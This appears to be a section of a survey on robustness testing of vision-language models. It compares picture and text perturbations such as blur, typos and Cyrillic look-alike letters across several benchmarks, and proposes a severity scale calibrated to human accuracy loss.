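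A picture can also help people understand misspelled text. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, give the example of a question about "sknuks" next to a photograph of a skunk. They trained vision-language models on examples with added captions, so that the text and the picture overlapped more. This reduced the average loss from spelling errors in the two smallest of five models, but not consistently in the other three.

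### One word, typed and as a picture

The Cyrillic alphabet has lookalikes for all the letters in "peace", so "реасе" typed in Cyrillic looks the same in most typefaces. But the computer stores different codes for the letters, for example 1088 for the Cyrillic "р" and 112 for the Latin "p". A language model that has a single token for "peace" would receive different tokens for the Cyrillic version.

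If someone takes a screenshot of each word in a typeface that draws the twins identically, the two screenshots have the same pixels. A vision-language model then receives the same input both times, so the swap can't affect its answer. The table compares this swap with other changes.

| Change to "peace" | Characters changed | Pixels changed in a screenshot | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic twins | 5 of 5 | None | peace |
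| "p3ac3" | 2 of 5 | Some | peace, perhaps more slowly |
| "pence" | 1 of 5 | Some | pence |
| Slight blur of the screenshot | 0 of 5 | Many | peace |

Of the edits to the characters, only the smallest changes the word. Testers can find out why a vision-language model fails by giving it the same text as a screenshot and in typed form. If the model can read only the screenshot, the character codes are the likely cause. If it can read only the typed version, the problem is visual, as with the shaded text in DecoyBench.

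A model can partly learn which character codes look alike. The best legibility model that Seth and colleagues trained received pictures of the words and had an F1 score of 0.91. Another, which received only the bytes that encode each character, scored 0.89. The byte model was given no letter shapes, but web text contains many cases of people typing "0" for "O". Both models also received the original word, which makes the task much easier than reading.

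### A joint benchmark from 2022

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of image and text perturbations in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*. They tested 12 models that handle both pictures and text. Their 17 image perturbations were the 15 from ImageNet-C plus speckle noise and a change of artistic style, each at five severities. Their 16 text perturbations ranged from typing errors to synonyms and rewrites in the passive voice.

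Qiu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to each judge whether 5,000 pairs of a picture and a caption still belonged together after one of the two had been altered. The volunteers said yes 99% of the time. This is a lenient check, since "An orange metal towl strainer fillet with apples" still fits a picture of apples in a strainer. The researchers also don't report including any mismatched pairs, so a volunteer who approved everything would have scored 100%.

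Whether picture or text changes did more harm depended on the task. In retrieval, where a model finds the picture that goes with a caption or the reverse, picture changes hurt six of seven model versions more than text changes did on one of the two datasets. In visual entailment, where a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, text changes lowered accuracy by about 8% and picture changes by 4% to 5%.

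In a third task, models judged whether a sentence was true of two pictures. Changing the text lowered accuracy at least as much as changing the pictures. One model, ALBEF, lost about 37% of its accuracy with either change, but that left it at about 52%, little better than guessing on a true-or-false task.

Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to picture changes than to text changes. That conclusion partly reflects their choice of text changes, because five of the 16 rewrote the whole sentence, and most of those did little harm. The table shows the relative losses of one model, TCL, with a separate average for the six changes to characters.

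| Task | Picture changes | All text changes | Character changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 10.0% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Visual entailment | 4.3% | 8.2% | 16.4% |

With character changes alone, text does more harm than pictures on both tasks.

### Why level 5 means different things

Ryan and colleagues applied five levels of noise to pictures and five levels of random character errors to the questions about them. The table gives the relative loss for the models without added captions.

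| Model | Picture, level 1 | Picture, level 5 | Text, level 1 | Text, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | 2.9% | 10.0% | 28.6% | 69.3% |
| SmolVLM 500M | 1.6% | 11.0% | 19.7% | 57.1% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 0.7% | 9.7% | 15.1% | 54.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | none | 0.7% | 25.0% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 0.9% | 5.5% | 23.2% | 77.9% |

These figures don't show that the models handle text worse than images. At level 1, "The elephant is in front of what?" became "The elephnt is in ront of what?", which people can easily read. But one level 5 version was "The elephan i nron oh?", which few people could answer. The filter meant to preserve meaning required a cosine similarity of only 0.2 between the vectors for the original and altered sentences.

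People also need to read the question to know what to look for in the picture. Once they know the question, they can search for the answer even if the picture is noisy.

### Damaging both inputs at once

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) studies how models combine a picture with text retrieved by a search. Four open models were asked 2,000 questions, such as what colour a bus is. They also received a document with the correct answer, sometimes alongside false copies that differed only in the answer. Because a false copy changes the meaning, the study tests how models handle conflicting evidence, not whether they tolerate harmless changes.

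The results for InternVL3, the most accurate of the four under these conditions, show how redundancy between the inputs works.

| | Correct document only | Correct document and 20 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 93% | 49% |
| Heavily blurred picture | 97% | about 10% |

The 10% is an estimate based on the other three figures and the size of the combined effect that Basavaraj and Chandel report. Blur did no harm when the only document was correct, because the model could take the answer from that document. With a clear picture and 20 false documents, the picture still showed the answer, so the fall to 49% is a real failure.

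The 10% is harder to judge because the study had no human participants. The blur was 16 pixels on pictures 640 pixels wide, equivalent to about 5.6 pixels on the 224-pixel pictures in the recognition experiments. At that level, people named roughly 60% of objects at a glance, so they might still get some of these questions right.

Basavaraj and Chandel also compared the models with an ideal observer, which adds up the evidence from the picture and the document. They measured evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds for one answer over another. Suppose the picture alone favours "red" by 7.4 to 1, a log-odds of 2.0, and the document alone favours "blue" by 6 to 1, a log-odds of 1.8. The ideal observer answers "red", because 2.0 − 1.8 leaves 0.2 in favour of "red".

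Real models give each source a weight. The smallest, a LLaVA model with 0.5 billion parameters, had weights of 0.59 for the picture and 0.78 for the text. In this example, its total would be 0.59 × 2.0 − 0.78 × 1.8, or −0.22, so it would answer "blue". InternVL3 had weights of 0.90 for the picture and 0.61 for the text, so it would answer "red" with more confidence than the ideal observer.

A model that repeats the document's answer may just be biased toward that word. To test this, the researchers swapped the answers in the picture and the document. For example, they used a picture of a red bus with a document that says "blue", and a picture of a blue bus with a document that says "red". In 28% to 41% of such pairs, the models gave the same answer both times, so they followed neither the picture nor the text consistently.

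A false document can also mislead newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.8% of 500 questions correctly with a correct document and 60.2% when the document contradicted the picture.

Log-odds put pictures and text on one scale, but that scale measures how strong the evidence is for the model, which may differ from how strong it is for people. If people clearly see a bus in a picture but the model barely detects it, the picture counts as weak evidence. By this measure the model makes no error when it ignores the picture, but a robustness test has to count that as a failure.

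Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) included people in their study, *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*. They asked four models to draw boxes around named objects, then searched for changes to the picture, the prompt or both that made the models fail. For pictures with a single object, the search made Qwen3-VL fail in 4% of cases by changing only the picture, 43% by changing only the text and 53% by changing both. Across 16 combinations of model and scene, changing only the picture was never significantly the most effective method.

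The 62 participants found the altered inputs clear enough to attempt the task in 60% to 76% of cases, depending on the model the search had targeted. When they attempted it, their boxes overlapped the correct ones much better than the models' boxes did (0.47 to 0.54 against 0.01 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match). The comparison favours people because the search had picked cases that were hard for the models. The researchers don't report how well people did on the unaltered inputs, so it is unknown how much the alterations worsened their performance.

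In *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, damaging the pictures and the instructions together also lowered performance substantially more than damaging either alone.

### How benchmarks set severity and check meaning

Many picture benchmarks use numbered levels of distortion, and some include human data on those levels. In *DistortBench* (2026), people's average rating of picture quality fell from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. For 22 of the 25 distortions, the rating never rose from one level to the next. These ratings confirm the order of the levels, but they don't show where a picture loses its meaning, because people can still recognise a car in a low-quality picture.

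*CHAOS* set its levels by whether people could read the charts. Its "hard" level is the highest at which at least one participant answered correctly. This criterion becomes more lenient as the number of participants grows. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

Text benchmarks more often count edits or set the probability of an error. Golsefid uses five levels but defines them with a different measure for each family of changes, so even two text changes at level 3 may not be equally severe. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, sets three levels of motor disturbance that move the arm about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres off course. It treats its changes to the instructions as categories and has no such scale for them.

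The table compares benchmarks that alter both pictures and text. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) compared batches of 150 altered pictures with the originals by eye and chose alteration strengths that seemed to keep the objects recognisable.

| Benchmark | Picture severity | Text severity | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Five levels | Five levels, but one for rewrites | Sentence vectors, and people who judged pairs |
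| Ryan and colleagues | Five levels | Five levels | Sentence vectors |
| *VLM-UQBench* | Chosen by eye | Error probability or number of swaps | The researchers' own inspection of the pictures |
| Weissl and colleagues | Continuous, from 0 to 1 | Error probability, from 10% to 90% | Limits on distance, and people who tried the task |

None of these methods gives a picture change and a text change the same human meaning.

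### Why 10% of one is not 10% of the other

Lowering a photograph's contrast by 10% hardly affects what people see. Misspelling 10% of the words in a text slows readers slightly, while replacing 10% of them can reverse a sentence's meaning. These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which change is more severe.

Weissl and colleagues note that their settings for pictures and text are "not metrically equivalent", but their overall score is an equally weighted average of a measure of picture difference and the share of characters changed. A 6% change to the characters therefore counts as much as a 6% loss of picture similarity, even if the edit reverses the meaning. They acknowledge that other weights might change the comparison.

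An equal drop in a model's accuracy on pictures and on text can mean different things, depending on how much accuracy people lose on the same inputs. Suppose a model loses 10 points on blurred pictures and 10 on misspelled questions, while people lose 12 points on the pictures and none on the questions. The model tolerates blur slightly better than people do, but its whole loss on the questions comes from misspellings that people can read.

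The amount of accuracy a model can lose also varies between tasks. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the accuracy that the picture adds. A 5-point loss is about 11% of the picture's contribution on MMBench, where it adds 47 points, but 42% on MMMU-Pro, where it adds 12. This makes results on different tasks easier to compare, but it still doesn't measure how the perturbations affect people.

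### A scale based on equal human loss

A common scale could define severity by how much accuracy people lose. The human difficulty score already does this for pictures, and the same idea would work for text if people answered the same questions in both experiments:

1. Choose questions that require both a picture and a text, with a fixed list of answers.
2. Have people answer the clean versions to set a baseline.
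3. Alter only the picture or only the text, at several severities, and give each version to people who haven't seen the item before.
4. For each type of change, find the settings at which people lose 5, 10 and 20 points.
5. Test models at those settings and compare their losses with people's.

The invented results below show how to read the scale.

| Condition | People | Model | Model's extra loss |
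|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 92% | |
| Blur at the 5-point setting | 90% | 84% | 3 points |
| Typing errors at the 5-point setting | 90% | 78% | 9 points |

The model loses 8 points to blur and 14 to typing errors, while people lose 5 to each. Compared with people, the model therefore handles typing errors worse than blur, whatever the blur radius or the number of misspelled words.

Because of its second limit, text needs an extra check for whether most people agree on a new answer. If they do, the edit has changed the question, and researchers should remove the item. Tramèr and colleagues' threshold of 70% agreement would be a reasonable start. Viewing conditions should also match for pictures and text, since a fifth of a second is enough to recognise many objects but not to read a paragraph. Giving people unlimited time and recording their response times would suit both.

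The amount of data needed is manageable. To measure a fall from 95% to 90% to within about 2 points, researchers would need roughly 1,300 answers in each condition. Testing ten picture changes and ten text changes at five severities each would take about 130,000 answers, close to the 120,000 that Shen and colleagues collected for pictures alone. Researchers would actually need somewhat more, because answers from the same person or about the same item are not independent. The results would also apply only to similar tasks and readers, so a test in another language would need new human data.

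The scale would be least informative for changes that don't reduce people's accuracy. Replacing letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and swapping letters inside a word would both score zero, although the swaps slow readers down. Response times could distinguish the two changes. If a model's accuracy drops on such items by more than random variation would explain, the model is failing on text that people understand.

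Two perturbations can also lower people's average score by the same amount in different ways. Blur might make every picture slightly harder, while a synonym program might ruin one question in twenty and leave the others untouched, yet both could lower the average by 5 points. Researchers would need several people's answers to each item to tell these cases apart, and could then drop the ruined questions before scoring any model.
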